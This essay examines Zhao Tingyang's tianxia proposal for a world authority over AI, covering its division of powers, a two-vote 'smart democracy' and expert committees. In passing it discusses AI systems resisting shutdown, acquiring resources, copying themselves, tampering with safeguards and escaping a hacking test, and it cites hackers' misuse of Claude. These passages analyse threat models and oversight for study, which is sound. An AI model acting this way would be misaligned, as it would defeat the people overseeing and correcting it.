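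Zhao seems less confident than his conditions suggest. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) includes his recommendation of a book by Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai. In the recommendation, Zhao writes that all strategies for responding to superintelligence have shortcomings "and may prove ineffective".

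### Whether the danger depends on consciousness

Zhao thinks that people can control any machine without self-awareness, however powerful it becomes. Many Western writers on superintelligence disagree. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to prevent that. Nick Bostrom argues more generally that staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal. Neither argument requires the machine to be self-aware or to hate people.

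Current systems do not need to be conscious to cause harm either. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Those hackers intended harm, but in the earlier imagined case of AI agents that escape from a hacking test, nobody has to intend any.

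| Danger | Requires consciousness? | Would Zhao's mechanism respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to attack a power grid | No | No |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's computers to finish a task | No | No, if its program stays the same |
| A system writes a successor without safeguards | No | Only if the trigger covers building other systems |
| A system rewrites its own rules | No | Yes, if it works |
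| A system rejects human authority because it wants to be free | Yes, on Zhao's account | Only when it tries to alter its program |

Zhao could reply that by self-consciousness he means only a capacity to reflect on one's own system and remake it with new rules, which is how his 2019 paper describes the challenge. A machine could have that capacity without any feelings, and he is right that it would be dangerous. But because reflecting and rewriting are themselves capacities, he could no longer say that the danger comes from self-consciousness rather than capacity. If he means an inner life instead, his claim is distinctive, but the evidence is against it.

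Consciousness would also be a bad basis for a rule. In *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of artificial intelligence and its limits"), Qin Zizhong objects that Zhao defined human self-consciousness without showing how an AI would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Qin proposes a test based on values, in which a mind must rank the things it values, including itself relative to its goals, in a connected and consistent order. Consistency alone proves little, since a shopping website can rank products consistently and people are often inconsistent. It is more useful to know how a system weighs itself against its task, but inspectors could study that without deciding whether the system is conscious. They could check whether it copies itself, evades shutdown or tampers with its safeguards.

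The need for a world authority depends on whether a system built in one place could do irreversible harm everywhere, and on whether anything short of such an authority could prevent it. Only a machine with enough power would meet that test, and it would not need to be conscious. Dropping consciousness from Zhao's argument makes it more urgent, because the danger no longer depends on a breakthrough that he thinks may never come. It also makes the authority more intrusive. An institution that policed only self-conscious machines would have no reason to inspect most AI companies, but one that policed dangerous capabilities would have to inspect software that people already use at work.

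### A contract with the machine

According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Yang instead argues in the book Zhao recommended that the greatest threat from superintelligence is its "autonomous logic", not malevolence, and that even a system that shared our values could ruin civilisation by carrying out human goals without limit.

In June 2026 the same centre, at Fudan, published *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence), which proposes a different remedy from Zhao's. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise regulators for treating AI as a product with a hazard rating. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sorts systems into minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. They call the risk from superintelligence "spherical", a term from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes people as living inside shared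 spheres. They argue that superintelligence would change the whole setting of human life, so no list of separate hazards could capture the risk. Here they draw on Zhao's idea of an "ontological event", one that gives human life and thought a new starting point.

This helps explain why a series of small changes might add up to something no safety test detects. But regulators cannot measure whether something is "spherical" in the way they can count how often a model evades shutdown, and a change in the structure of existence has no obvious threshold at which anyone should intervene.

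Yang and colleagues propose contracts between humans and machines as a remedy. They call the alliances that nations formed under pressure to survive "negative" contracts, and observe that a state may withdraw from one when it becomes strong enough. They want a "positive" contract instead, in which software would monitor for ethical friction between people and AI, suspend any conflict that arose, and refer it to humans for a decision. Their report uses a four-valued logic for this. In the best-known logic of that kind, a statement can be true, false, both or neither, so a system can record a conflict without settling it immediately.

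Suspending a dispute until people have considered it is a sensible rule for a machine that accepts the rule. But a superintelligence could become strong enough to withdraw from the contract, just as a powerful state can leave an alliance, and calling the contract positive does not prevent this. A developer could also omit the contract, as it could omit Zhao's mechanism. A world institution might make every developer include the contract, so the report's proposal and Zhao's could work together until the machine exists. After that, neither offers much assurance that the machine would keep to the contract.

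### A shared subject

Zhao's warnings are hard to reconcile with a hope he expressed to Hanafi in 2023. He imagined a very advanced AI supplementing human minds, or working alongside them, and eventually creating an "AI-human trans-subjectivity" smarter and less ideological than people are now. By trans-subjectivity he means a standpoint that no single party dictates. He rewrote the Golden Rule with the same aim, so that the other person's view of harm counts as well as one's own.

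Song (2021) finds that Chinese philosophers' views of AI are closer to the hope than to the warning. *Intelligence and Wisdom*, Song's collection of essays by nine of them, links their calmer attitude to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions that do not place humanity above everything else. People have always lived with other kinds of beings, they argue, and living with more capable ones need not end badly. That is a reason not to panic, but other animals have also always lived with more capable beings, and many species did not survive the arrival of humans.

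Zhao's two positions would be consistent if AI remained a tool without a self, since it could help people understand one another without becoming a party itself. But then there would be no second subject to share anything with. If AI did become a subject, it would be the kind of machine Zhao wants to destroy before it can remake itself.

Zhao's 2019 paper says that AI would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility grows out of these. The Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development* takes nearly the opposite view. It predicts that the current method of training models on human feedback will fail for superintelligence, and expresses hope that such a system could develop empathy and altruism of its own. Zhao is right that a machine that learned from people might learn envy and ambition along with kindness. But a machine with no concern for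 human values would have no reason to spare people who got in its way, and it could not follow his Golden Rule without understanding what people would not want done to them. Zhao could ask for a machine that knows human values without sharing human desires, but no one yet knows whether such a machine can be built.

The Golden Rule also applies to how humans treat AI. A self-conscious AI would presumably not want a self-destruct mechanism inside it, and tianxia is supposed to exclude no one. A world institution would have to decide whether to treat such an AI as a member with interests or as a hazard to contain. Zhao's support for the self-destruct mechanism commits him to treating it as a hazard.

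## The proposed institution: a world level above the states

Zhao would keep the existing states and add a second political level above them. He explained the plan in Berlin, in his replies to Neuhäuser and to Robin Celikates, a philosopher at the Free University. The new level would consist of a world constitution and its institutions, and each state would still run its domestic affairs. In his reply to Celikates, Zhao listed the world-scale problems the new level would deal with: world peace, clashes of civilisations, nuclear weapons, climate change, energy, AI, gene science, the internet, global finance, and human obligations and rights.

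The last item could undo the division, because almost any domestic decision affects somebody's rights. Zhao thinks everyone receives a full set of rights on credit at birth, and anyone who violates another person's right loses the matching right of their own. He told Neuhäuser that a seven-year sentence for murder would be a moral disaster. A world institution that enforced this view would decide criminal sentences, and it could also claim a say over how police use facial recognition. Unless the world level protects only a few basic rights, states would keep much less authority than Zhao suggests.

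Zhao has not drafted the constitution. His account of the Zhou system is the closest he comes to a detailed design, although he does not recommend copying it. In *A Political Philosophy of World*, Zhao says that the Zhou centre controlled rivers and important minerals, decided whether a state's government was legitimate, and supervised social and political conditions inside the states. In his 2006 article, he says that the centre recognised governments but never interfered unless one member declared war on another. AI authorities based on these two accounts would be very different. An institution with the supervisory powers could inspect a laboratory before anything went wrong, whereas one that waited for an attack could not prevent an accident and would act too late if the first accident were fatal.

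The Zhou system also let a state stay outside as long as it kept the peace. A future system could not safely copy this rule, because a peaceful outsider could still build a machine that endangers everyone. Zhao's principle that nobody is outside would cover such a state, but it also means that a state could not simply decline to join.

### Whether this would be a world state

Zhao told Celikates that he does not want a world state. His plan keeps the present states and does not turn people into "world citizens" without local ties. He considers such citizens a fiction as long as there is no political world for them to belong to. He calls the structure a network, in which relations define the political units.

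But a world institution that keeps the states could still be a world state itself. Germany is a state even though its *Länder* run their own schools and police. A world institution would differ from a federal world state if it had no army or taxes of its own, could not extend its own powers, or let its members leave. Zhao has not said which of these limits would apply. In 2008 he criticised the UN for being "far from a world government in power", which suggests that he had a world government in mind. The political theorist Yang Shangru (2017), in *Schmitt的思想是否可構成對普世帝國的批判* ("Can Schmitt's thought serve as a critique of universal empire?"), sees no essential difference between the tianxia system and a universal empire. By "universal empire" he means any world government that stands above all states and arbitrates between them, whatever it is called.

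The network is meant to have no dominant centre. But Ralph Weber, a professor at Basel, said in Berlin that he suspected Zhao's book casts China as the new core, although Zhao never says so openly. Zhao told Neuhäuser that tianxia comes from Chinese philosophy but does not belong to China, and that someone from Liechtenstein or Brazil could just as well have proposed it.

A network can still have a dominant centre. The internet has no single owner, but its addresses depend on one master directory, and until 2016 the American government oversaw the organisation that manages that directory. A world institution for AI could similarly depend on the few countries that make the chips or employ the experts. Zhao's 2008 paper also fits badly with the idea of a network. In it, he follows Mozi in arguing that political order must come down from the highest level, and wants the world, states and families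 to be "nothing but the different presences of one institution". A state whose government must match the world's has less freedom at home than the two-level plan is meant to give it. Zhao's later rejection of hierarchy suggests he has moved away from this view, but he has not said how much uniformity he still wants.

Zhao does not think the UN could stand above states, however well it worked, because it serves their interests. He cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens's view that the UN even strengthens the system of states. Zhao thinks the future world needs to be rebuilt rather than made from a new combination of old parts. By this standard, the UN's new AI bodies, which advise governments, would not count as a higher level either.

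### World sovereignty and common ownership

According to Zarrow, *All under Heaven* reserves questions that affect all humanity for world sovereignty. The world would then set the rules for every state, whereas today one state or bloc sets them for the world. Zarrow also finds that the book gives little detail about what the system would look like and does not discuss its economic basis.

A sovereign in the usual sense has no authority above it on any subject. Zhao divides sovereignty by subject, as federations do, so a government could have final authority over its schools and still have to obey a world rule on nuclear weapons. This works as long as people can tell the subjects apart, which is difficult with AI because schools, hospitals and armies all use it, and sometimes use the same model.

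Neuhäuser asked who would own the world and the means of production in a tianxia system. Zhao answered that everyone must own the world in common and that nobody may take possession of it. He hoped that Confucian improvement would lead to a fairer distribution, but did not expect equal incomes worldwide in the foreseeable future. He did not say who would own global systems such as the internet, payment networks or AI models. Zhao probably means only that no power may treat the world as its property, since Zarrow reports that Zhao finds the old Confucian ideal of the world as common property too idealistic.

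Common ownership in the stronger sense would greatly change how AI is governed. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which American officials commissioned, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run the plants capable of producing bomb material. Individual countries would keep the less dangerous work. The report argued that inspectors could not reliably police rival national programmes. If the same is true of AI, the world institution would have to run the most powerful data centres itself, which would give it much more power than writing safety rules for companies would.

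### Dividing the control of AI

Zhao lists AI as a single item, which, if taken literally, would put even spam filters under world sovereignty. The criterion Zarrow reports, that a question must affect all humanity, is narrower and more sensible. One way to apply it is to ask whether an activity could do grave harm in other countries that their governments could not prevent. Zhao has not worked through particular uses of AI, so the table applies this test to some. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they are all that someone with suitable computers needs to run a copy.

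| Activity | World level | State level | Who has the main say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Whether the training is safe enough to begin | Taxes, employment, copyright, privacy | World, for the most dangerous models |
| Building a data centre | Registration of the largest sites | Land, water, electricity | State |
| Exporting chips | Who may buy the most powerful chips, and on what conditions | Factory rules, ordinary customs checks | World |
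| Releasing model weights | Whether anyone may publish a dangerous model | How people at home may use it | World, for dangerous models |
| Military use | Systems that could start or widen a war | Supplies, repairs, training of soldiers | Both |
| Consumer products | Dangerous abilities of the underlying model | Prices, content, privacy, consumer protection | State |

Training belongs to the world level only when the resulting model could be dangerous far away, so the institution needs a threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. But better methods let developers achieve the same result with fewer calculations. If the number needed halved every year, then after ten years developers would need only about a thousandth as many, and a fixed threshold would miss models as capable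 as those it was written to catch. If the institution could lower the threshold whenever it liked, it could solve this problem, but it could also decide how much of the industry it controlled.

A gas-powered data centre has local effects, because the people nearby live with the noise and share the water and electricity, but it also falls under three items on Zhao's list: AI, energy and climate change. If the world level had full control over each item, it would end up deciding planning applications. Registration would be enough for most sites, since the institution would then know where dangerous training could take place, and the state would still decide whether to build.

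Chip exports can't be a purely domestic matter, because they always involve at least two countries. They are also where the world level would meet the strongest resistance. In *人工智能治理中的技术自主权* ("Technological autonomy in AI governance"), the Chinese legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (2025; not the philosopher Zhao) argues that each state has a right to technological autonomy. A state could direct its own AI industry, choose its foreign partners, and retaliate in equal measure against interference. He counts American limits on chip exports as interference, including a January 2025 plan that the Trump administration withdrew a few months later. Washington defends such limits on national security grounds.

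Under world sovereignty, neither government could act alone, so the United States could not ban the sale and China could not retaliate. A ban that protects the exporter at the buyer's expense also fails the test of Confucian improvement. A sale that requires the buyer to follow safety rules might pass, because the seller earns money, the buyer gets the chips and everyone else is safer. The United States would give up the most under this rule, because it would lose a means of pressure that no other country has to the same degree.

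Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is the clearest case for the world level. People abroad can copy them within hours, and no government can recall the copies. Zhao Jingwu says that each state may restrict foreign models on its own territory. Such restrictions work against a company that sells a service, but hardly against a criminal who has downloaded the weights. Most published models are not dangerous, though, and they give poorer countries access to AI that they could not afford to build. A world rule that banned all publication would do these countries more harm than good.

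Military uses of AI are the hardest to divide between the world level and the states. Zhao lists world peace and nuclear weapons among the matters for the world level, so the world institution would govern a system that could launch missiles but not one that schedules repairs to army lorries. But an army could use the same general model for both, and it would not want foreigners to find out how it was using the model. The Zhou states kept their own armies, and Zhao has not said whether today's states would keep theirs.

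The states would regulate most consumer products. Countries disagree about what a chatbot may say to a child or how long a company may keep a conversation, and a bad rule in one country does little damage in another. Zhao's soup needs this kind of variety. Pfannkuche similarly suggested in Berlin that, in a world without an outside, regions with different aims and beliefs could each have their own laws, and people could move between them. The world level would intervene only if the model behind a product could threaten humanity, for instance by helping someone make a virus.

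Zhao Jingwu gives the state authority over most of these activities, which Zhao Tingyang's list would place under the authority of the world. Zhao Jingwu derives technological autonomy from sovereignty over cyberspace, a principle that the Chinese government has promoted for years. His article shows that Chinese lawyers, like American officials, currently argue about AI in terms far from those of the tianxia system.

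### Who settles a dispute over the boundary

Suppose a government trains a very large model to plan treatment in its public hospitals. The government calls this health policy, and the world institution calls it training a frontier model. Both descriptions are true, so somebody has to decide which one determines who has authority over the project.

Yang Shangru argues that the tianxia system still faces the question of who decides, which the German jurist Carl Schmitt raised against international plans for peace. If the world institution decides which projects it governs, it sets the limits of its own power. If a state's government decides, it can avoid any rule by calling a project domestic. An independent court looks better than either, but the states would have to agree on its judges and obey it when they lost.

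Celikates similarly asked Zhao who would finally define harmony and the common good, and whether defining them was not itself a political act. Zhao replied that the definition should rest on the conditions of existence, because otherwise it would become one more political dispute. This standard might rule out a machine likely to destroy humanity, since nothing could coexist with it. But it does not help with the hospital model, where the dispute is about how likely the danger is and how much delay in treating patients is acceptable.

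The Zhou system offers no solution either, because nobody stood above both the centre and the states to settle disputes between them. Zhao writes that a centre which betrayed justice or abused its powers lost its legitimacy, and that revolution was then justified. The threat of revolution may deter a tyrant, but it is a poor way to settle routine disputes, such as whether a hospital needs a licence.

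### What "above the states" has meant in practice

On paper, the UN Security Council sets the limits of its own power. It decides what counts as a threat to peace, and no court has clear authority to overturn its decisions. A state cannot escape the Council's binding sanctions by claiming that a matter is domestic.

Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, is a useful precedent for governing AI. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council sets the duty and each state writes its own law, much as the world level and the states would divide the work in Zhao's system. A similar resolution could require every government to license the training of frontier models.

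It would have two weaknesses. The duty would fall on governments, so a developer would face no penalty if its government did nothing, and many states have carried out Resolution 1540 only in part. The United States and China, where most leading developers are based, could also veto any measure against their companies.

EU law has taken precedence over national law since the Court of Justice's 1964 ruling in *Costa v ENEL*. Many EU rules also bind companies directly, so a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that its government has failed to act. No country can veto the Court's rulings. The EU is closer than the Security Council to what Zhao wants, although in 2006 he dismissed it as "just a company" of nation-states that competes with other regions and deepens their separation from the world.

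EU members have kept control of national security, so the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or security purposes. This is almost the reverse of the division of powers that Zhao's argument requires. The EU regulates many consumer products, which he could safely leave to the states, but not the military uses that his theory gives the most reason to control. Members can also leave the EU, as Britain did in 2020.

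Even the European Union has not fully settled whether its own court or national courts have final authority. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds, because it thought both EU institutions had exceeded their powers. The European Commission started proceedings against Germany in 2021 but dropped them that year after the German government promised to respect EU law. The Constitutional Court never withdrew its claim to review such cases.

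The two higher levels have also conflicted with each other. In 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it suspected of financing terrorism, and the EU froze his assets as the Council required. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation freezing his assets, as it applied to him, because he had been given no chance to answer the evidence. The Court could not cancel the UN listing, so EU members still had a UN duty to freeze his money after the Court had ruled against the regulation that did so. The UN took him off its list in 2012.

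Europe can tolerate such uncertainty because governments can unfreeze an account or sell a bond. But if a country releases model weights before a court rules on the dispute, the release cannot be undone. This supports Zhao's demand for a final authority better than his general complaints about the UN do. However, it supports only a power to halt irreversible acts until a court has ruled, which the institution could have without final authority over everything else connected with AI.

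### What the proposal names and what it leaves blank

Zhao names a constitution, a popular vote and two expert committees. In Berlin he also listed a global currency, perhaps digital, among the material conditions for a tianxia system, but he did not say who would issue it. The Zhou system settled several of the other questions, though often in ways that would not suit a modern institution.

| Function | The Zhou system, as Zhao describes it | The future system, in Zhao's papers and Berlin replies |
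|---|---|---|
| Basic law | Common laws under the centre | A world constitution, with no draft |
| Making decisions | A king and nobles | A popular vote and two expert committees |
| Carrying out decisions | The king's government | Blank |
| Judging disputes between states | The centre | Blank |
| Judging disputes between the two levels | No judge; revolution as a last resort | Blank |
| Inspection | The centre supervised the states | Blank |
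| Armed force | Six divisions for the centre, three for a large state | Blank |
| Revenue | Contributions in proportion to each state's products and natural resources | Blank |
| Currency | Not described | A global currency, with no issuer |
| Membership | Open to all, with peaceful outsiders tolerated | Everyone included, with no rules for joining or leaving |

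## How the institution would decide

Zhao has designed only one of the future institution's functions in detail, its decision-making. Under his "smart democracy", the public votes on what it wants, and committees of experts then approve or reject the result based on whether it is feasible. Zhao and colleagues record that, in Berlin, he hoped this system would be the basis of a world constitution. His 2021 essay *A Feasible Smart Democracy* gives fuller rules, but they are for a single society or state, and his examples are national elections, not decisions about AI.

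Zhao brings in experts because he thinks companies manufacture much of public opinion. Those that control finance, internet platforms, data and AI offer services that people cannot do without, and through them shape what users want. He calls the result "publicracy", a system that follows every democratic procedure while a few powerful groups decide what the public thinks. A vote on AI would be especially exposed to this influence, because some AI companies also run the platforms where voters would read about it.

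### Jizi's five votes

Zhao takes his model from the "Great Plan", a chapter of the *Book of Documents*, one of the oldest Chinese classics. According to legend, Jizi, an uncle of the defeated Shang king, refused to serve the Zhou conquerors but gave their king nine strategies for ruling. Zhao thinks later writers compiled the text, perhaps from Jizi's own ideas.

One strategy deals with difficult questions of state. The ruler, the ministers and the common people each have one vote, and divination supplies two more. In the original text, one diviner reads the cracks in a heated tortoise shell and another counts yarrow stalks. Zhao argues that people then trusted divination as they now trust science, so he treats these as votes cast by knowledge. He reduces the procedure to four rules:

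1. If all five votes agree, the proposal is the best choice.
2. If both divinations and only one of the three human votes support it, the ruler may adopt it with caution.
3. If one divination opposes it, it may do for an action at home but is too risky for an action abroad.
4. If both divinations oppose it, nobody should act on it, even if all the human votes are in favour.

The diviners can therefore block a proposal that everyone else wants. The list doesn't cover a proposal supported by both divinations and two human votes, but presumably this would rank between the first two rules.

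The procedure has no track record, because the Zhou never used it. Zhao (2024) says in *Rumo a uma democracia esperta* ("Towards a smart democracy") that the king accepted Jizi's other eight strategies and left this one out. It did not suit a monarchy, and the Zhou were beginning to trust historical experience more than divination.

### One vote for and one against

The modern version has no ruler or ministers. The public has one collective vote, and a scientific committee and a humanities committee have one each. If one committee objects to the public's choice, the proposal waits "until conditions are right". If both reject it, the public must come up with another plan. The government carries out approved proposals.

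Zhao has since simplified this. In his 2023 conversation with Hanafi and his 2024 interview with the Russian journal, he mentioned only a scientific committee. In his 2024 article he also proposes a single scientific committee, but with seats for philosophers, economists and historians, so the humanities would take part in the debate without having a separate veto.

Each member of the public has one vote for and one vote against, and may use both, either or neither. An option's net support is its votes for minus its votes against, and the option with the highest net support wins. In Zhao's example, option A has 51% for and 31% against, a net support of 20 points. Option B has 41% for and 11% against, a net support of 30 points, so B wins although fewer people voted for it. If two options tie, the one with more votes for wins.

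Zhao considers the vote against more important than the vote for. He argues that people's desires tend to divide them, whereas their fears are often about threats to their safety or freedom, which many others also fear. A vote against therefore suits decisions about a technology that could endanger everyone. He also says that if voters could have only one vote, it should be a vote against. Under that rule, an option nobody had heard of could win because it would attract no opposition. The economist Roger Myerson showed in 2002 that when voters can only vote against, even a candidate everybody dislikes may have a chance of winning.

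Zhao's main argument for giving each person a vote against a candidate as well as a vote for one is that this protects minorities. He imagines a candidate A who would benefit everyone equally, and a candidate B who would give 51% of the people a little more than that and 49% a little less. With one vote each, selfish voters elect B by 51 to 49. But the second vote doesn't change this if everyone uses it. The 51% vote for B and against A, the 49% do the opposite, and B wins with net support of 2 points to A's −2. A can win only if slightly more than 4 of the 51 percentage points, or about one in twelve of B's supporters, don't use their vote against A. That is a small share, but it requires restraint from people Zhao assumes are selfish.

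### A world ballot on frontier AI

Suppose that the world votes on what to do about training frontier models, and that everyone uses both votes. "Halt" would stop all such training, "license" would allow it only after safety checks, and "no limit" would leave developers free. The percentages are invented:

| Option | For | Against | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 46% | 38% | 8 |
| License | 34% | 7% | 27 |
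| No limit | 20% | 55% | −35 |

An ordinary ballot would produce a halt, which has the most supporters. Under Zhao's rule, licensing would win easily because few people object to it. He hopes the rule will work this way, favoring proposals that most people can live with, while campaigns that frighten or anger a large minority draw votes against their own proposals.

Votes would be counted by person rather than by state. China and India together have more than a third of the world's population, while the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, has about 4%. Even if every American voter opposed a proposal, it would barely affect the result.

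### What voting theory adds

Zhao sets aside two well-known problems with voting. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet found that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no option beats all the others. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhao concludes that no voting system can be perfect, and that he can therefore ignore the problem and look for improvements. That is a good reason to keep voting, but he still needs to find out how his own rule fails.

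Zhao's rule is the same as the Borda count when there are three options and everyone uses both votes. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this count in 1770. It gives two points to each voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the third. Subtracting one point from each score gives 1, 0 and −1, which are Zhao's vote for, no vote and vote against. If voters are honest, what mathematicians have proved about the Borda count therefore holds for Zhao's rule.

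Part of this is good news for him. The Borda count never elects an option that would lose to each of the others in a direct contest, whereas an ordinary ballot can. But it can also pass over an option that would beat each of the others. Suppose that these rankings lie behind the world ballot:

| First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | License | No limit | 46% |
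| License | No limit | Halt | 25% |
| No limit | License | Halt | 13% |
| License | Halt | No limit | 9% |
| No limit | Halt | License | 7% |

These rankings produce the totals given earlier. Yet 53% of the voters prefer a halt to licensing, and 55% prefer a halt to no limit, so a halt would beat either option in a two-way vote. Licensing wins under Zhao's rule because 80% prefer it to no limit. Other rankings would produce the same totals even if 54% of voters preferred licensing to a halt, so readers cannot tell from the published result which of the two most voters prefer.

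This matters because the committees might strike out an option. If they ruled "no limit" unacceptable before the vote, a halt would beat licensing by 53 to 47. If they ruled it out afterwards, licensing would stand. The order of the two stages could therefore decide the policy, even if no voter changed their mind. One of Arrow's conditions is meant to prevent a losing option from changing which of the others wins.

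Voters may also have a reason to be dishonest. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any voting rule with three or more possible winners sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting their preferences, unless it relies on chance or makes one voter a dictator. Under Zhao's rule, the obvious trick is to vote against the closest rival and not against the option one likes least:

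| How people use their vote against | Halt | License | No limit | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone opposes their last choice | 8 | 27 | −35 | License |
| 19 of the 46 points for a halt turn against licensing | 8 | 8 | −16 | Halt, on the tie rule |
| All supporters of a halt and of licensing oppose each other | −1 | −19 | 20 | No limit |

In the bottom row, the two larger camps cast their votes against each other, so nobody votes against unlimited training. It wins even though 55% of voters like it least. Borda reportedly told his critics that his scheme was meant only for honest men. Companies that wanted no limits could win without persuading a majority, by encouraging the other two camps to fear each other. Zhao's theory of publicracy predicts this sort of manipulation.

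One remedy is a ballot that José Carlos Alcantud and Annick Laruelle analysed in 2014. Each voter may approve, disapprove or stay neutral on each option, and the option with the highest net support (approvals minus disapprovals) wins. The two larger camps could then vote against each other's first choice and against unlimited training. If all voters disapproved of everything except their first choice, a halt would win, but with a net support of −8.

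Zhao asked Roger Ames whether Donald Trump would have won the 2016 election under the two-vote rule. Ames thought that Trump would probably have lost, but that his opponent would also have had negative net support, and asked whether that was a win. Zhao regards such a result as a sign that a society has lost its basic consensus, but he does not say what should happen next. Under his rule, each vote for an option adds one to the total and each vote against subtracts one, so every option can have negative net support only if people cast more votes against than for, as angry voters might. A world institution would need to settle whether the least unpopular option then takes effect or nothing does.

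Whoever writes the ballot also has power. Suppose it offers four slightly different kinds of licence, and the votes for and against licensing divide equally among them. Each kind then has 8.5% for and 1.75% against, a net support of 6.75 points, so a halt wins with 8, even though the four licences together have 27. Jizi's procedure began with a question that troubled the ruler, but Zhao has removed the ruler without saying who would choose the questions instead.

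### What the committees would judge

If licensing wins the honest ballot, it goes to the committees. The scientists might ask whether inspectors could find every large training run and whether safety tests could identify a dangerous model. The humanities committee might ask whether courts with different legal traditions could all apply the rule. Voters know little about these questions, so expert advice would improve the decision.

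But feasibility is often a matter of degree. If safety tests caught nine dangerous models out of ten, somebody would have to decide whether nine was enough. Zhao himself argues that facts cannot settle questions of value. Everyone needs food and water, he says, but it does not follow that a society should guarantee them equally to all. Scientists can likewise estimate the chance that a model will escape human control, but the estimate does not determine what chance people should accept.

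In his 2024 article, Zhao gives the experts the broader task of deciding which of the public's wishes are "right", meaning both rationally acceptable and practicable. The experts could then reject a practicable halt because they thought it unreasonable. This raises the question of whether such a veto is legitimate. It also blurs the division between what people want and what is possible, which the whole design depends on.

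Zhao is also unclear about how many options the expert committees would see. In some places, the public vote produces one winner, which the experts approve or reject. In others, it produces a set of candidates, and the experts make the final choice with their own votes for and against. On the second reading, both a halt and licensing could reach the experts, who might choose the halt even though its net public support was 19 points lower. They would then be deciding what was desirable, which Zhao reserves for the public.

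### When the committees disagree

Under Jizi's third rule, one oracle's objection blocks a foreign action but not a domestic one. A tianxia system has no outside, so it has no foreign affairs. If every action counts as domestic, one committee's objection never stops anything. But if every action that reaches another country counts as foreign, one objection stops almost everything the world level might do about AI. Zhao later called the rule "strange" and suggested it may have made sense only in its ancient context.

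His own version replaces it with a delay, but he does not say who decides when conditions are right. If the objecting committee decides, it effectively has a veto. He admits that there don't have to be two committees and that he chose the number out of respect for Jizi. He wonders why Jizi didn't use three divinations, since agreement between two of the three would have been authoritative enough. A third committee would prevent ties, and so would the single committee in his later writings.

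The third rule may still contain a useful idea. In Berlin, Zhao explained it as permitting action in a "controllable" domestic setting but not risky ventures abroad. For AI, the important distinction is whether people can correct a mistake. One committee's approval might be enough to test a model in an isolated data centre, while publishing its weights would require approval from both. A temporary halt would usually need only one committee's approval, because developers can resume training later. Even a halt is not fully reversible, however, because patients waiting for a drug that AI might have helped to find would not get the lost time back.

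Requiring two approvals blocks more good proposals as well as more bad ones. Suppose that each committee wrongly rejects 10% of good proposals and wrongly approves 10% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, only 1% of bad proposals pass, but 19% of good ones fail. If either is enough, 99% of good proposals pass, but so do 19% of bad ones. Requiring both approvals is therefore a good idea when the main danger is a reckless new project, but much less attractive when the proposal is itself a safety measure.

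### What happens while nobody has decided

Rejecting a proposal leaves things as they were. When a kingdom was deciding whether to go to war, that was usually the cautious result, because the army stayed at home. The "Great Plan" says that if both divinations go against human wishes, keeping still brings good fortune and acting brings misfortune.

If the law permits AI training until somebody forbids it, training continues whether the world institution's committees reject a halt, licensing, or even "no limit", because they can only turn down proposals and cannot substitute their own. Deferring the licensing plan would therefore put "no limit" into effect for as long as the delay lasted, although the public ranked that option last, with a net support of −35.

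The delay could be dangerous. In the earlier example of ten developers whose failures are independent, the chance of a catastrophe over two years is about 18% if nobody follows the safety rule and 2% if everyone does. If a committee spent two years perfecting a good rule, it would expose the world to most of that added risk, even if all its members were honest and competent and each of their objections was correct.

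The constitution could reverse the default and ban the most dangerous training until the institution approves it, just as a company may not sell a new medicine until drug regulators accept the evidence for it. If the institution then deferred a licensing plan, nobody could train a frontier model in the meantime. But training would remain banned even if the committees rejected a halt, and a minority of experts could keep it banned by never agreeing to anything else. The people who write the constitution would have to choose whether they feared wrongly allowing training more than wrongly banning it, and so would settle much of the world's AI policy before the first ballot.

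One compromise would be to attach an interim rule to every proposal. The licensing plan, for example, could let developers keep running existing models but bar them from training more capable ones while the committees study the plan. The restriction would end after a year unless the public renewed it. Zhao's design doesn't rule this out, but the committees might object to the interim rule too, so it would have to take effect without their approval.

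### Who picks the experts

Hanafi asked Zhao who would nominate the experts, and pointed out that experts are often divided along political lines. Zhao replied that nomination is always a problem and has no perfect solution. He proposed choosing experts by reputation, which he regards as an obvious social fact. The committee would consist of leading scientists, such as winners of important prizes. He granted that some reputations may be undeserved and that experts have political leanings, and said the best one could expect was that they would be honest.

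Reputation is a fairly good way to keep out cranks, but it does not settle the disputes that a committee on AI would face. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. All three would qualify for Zhao's committee, so a nominator could get the verdict they wanted by choosing among equally famous people.

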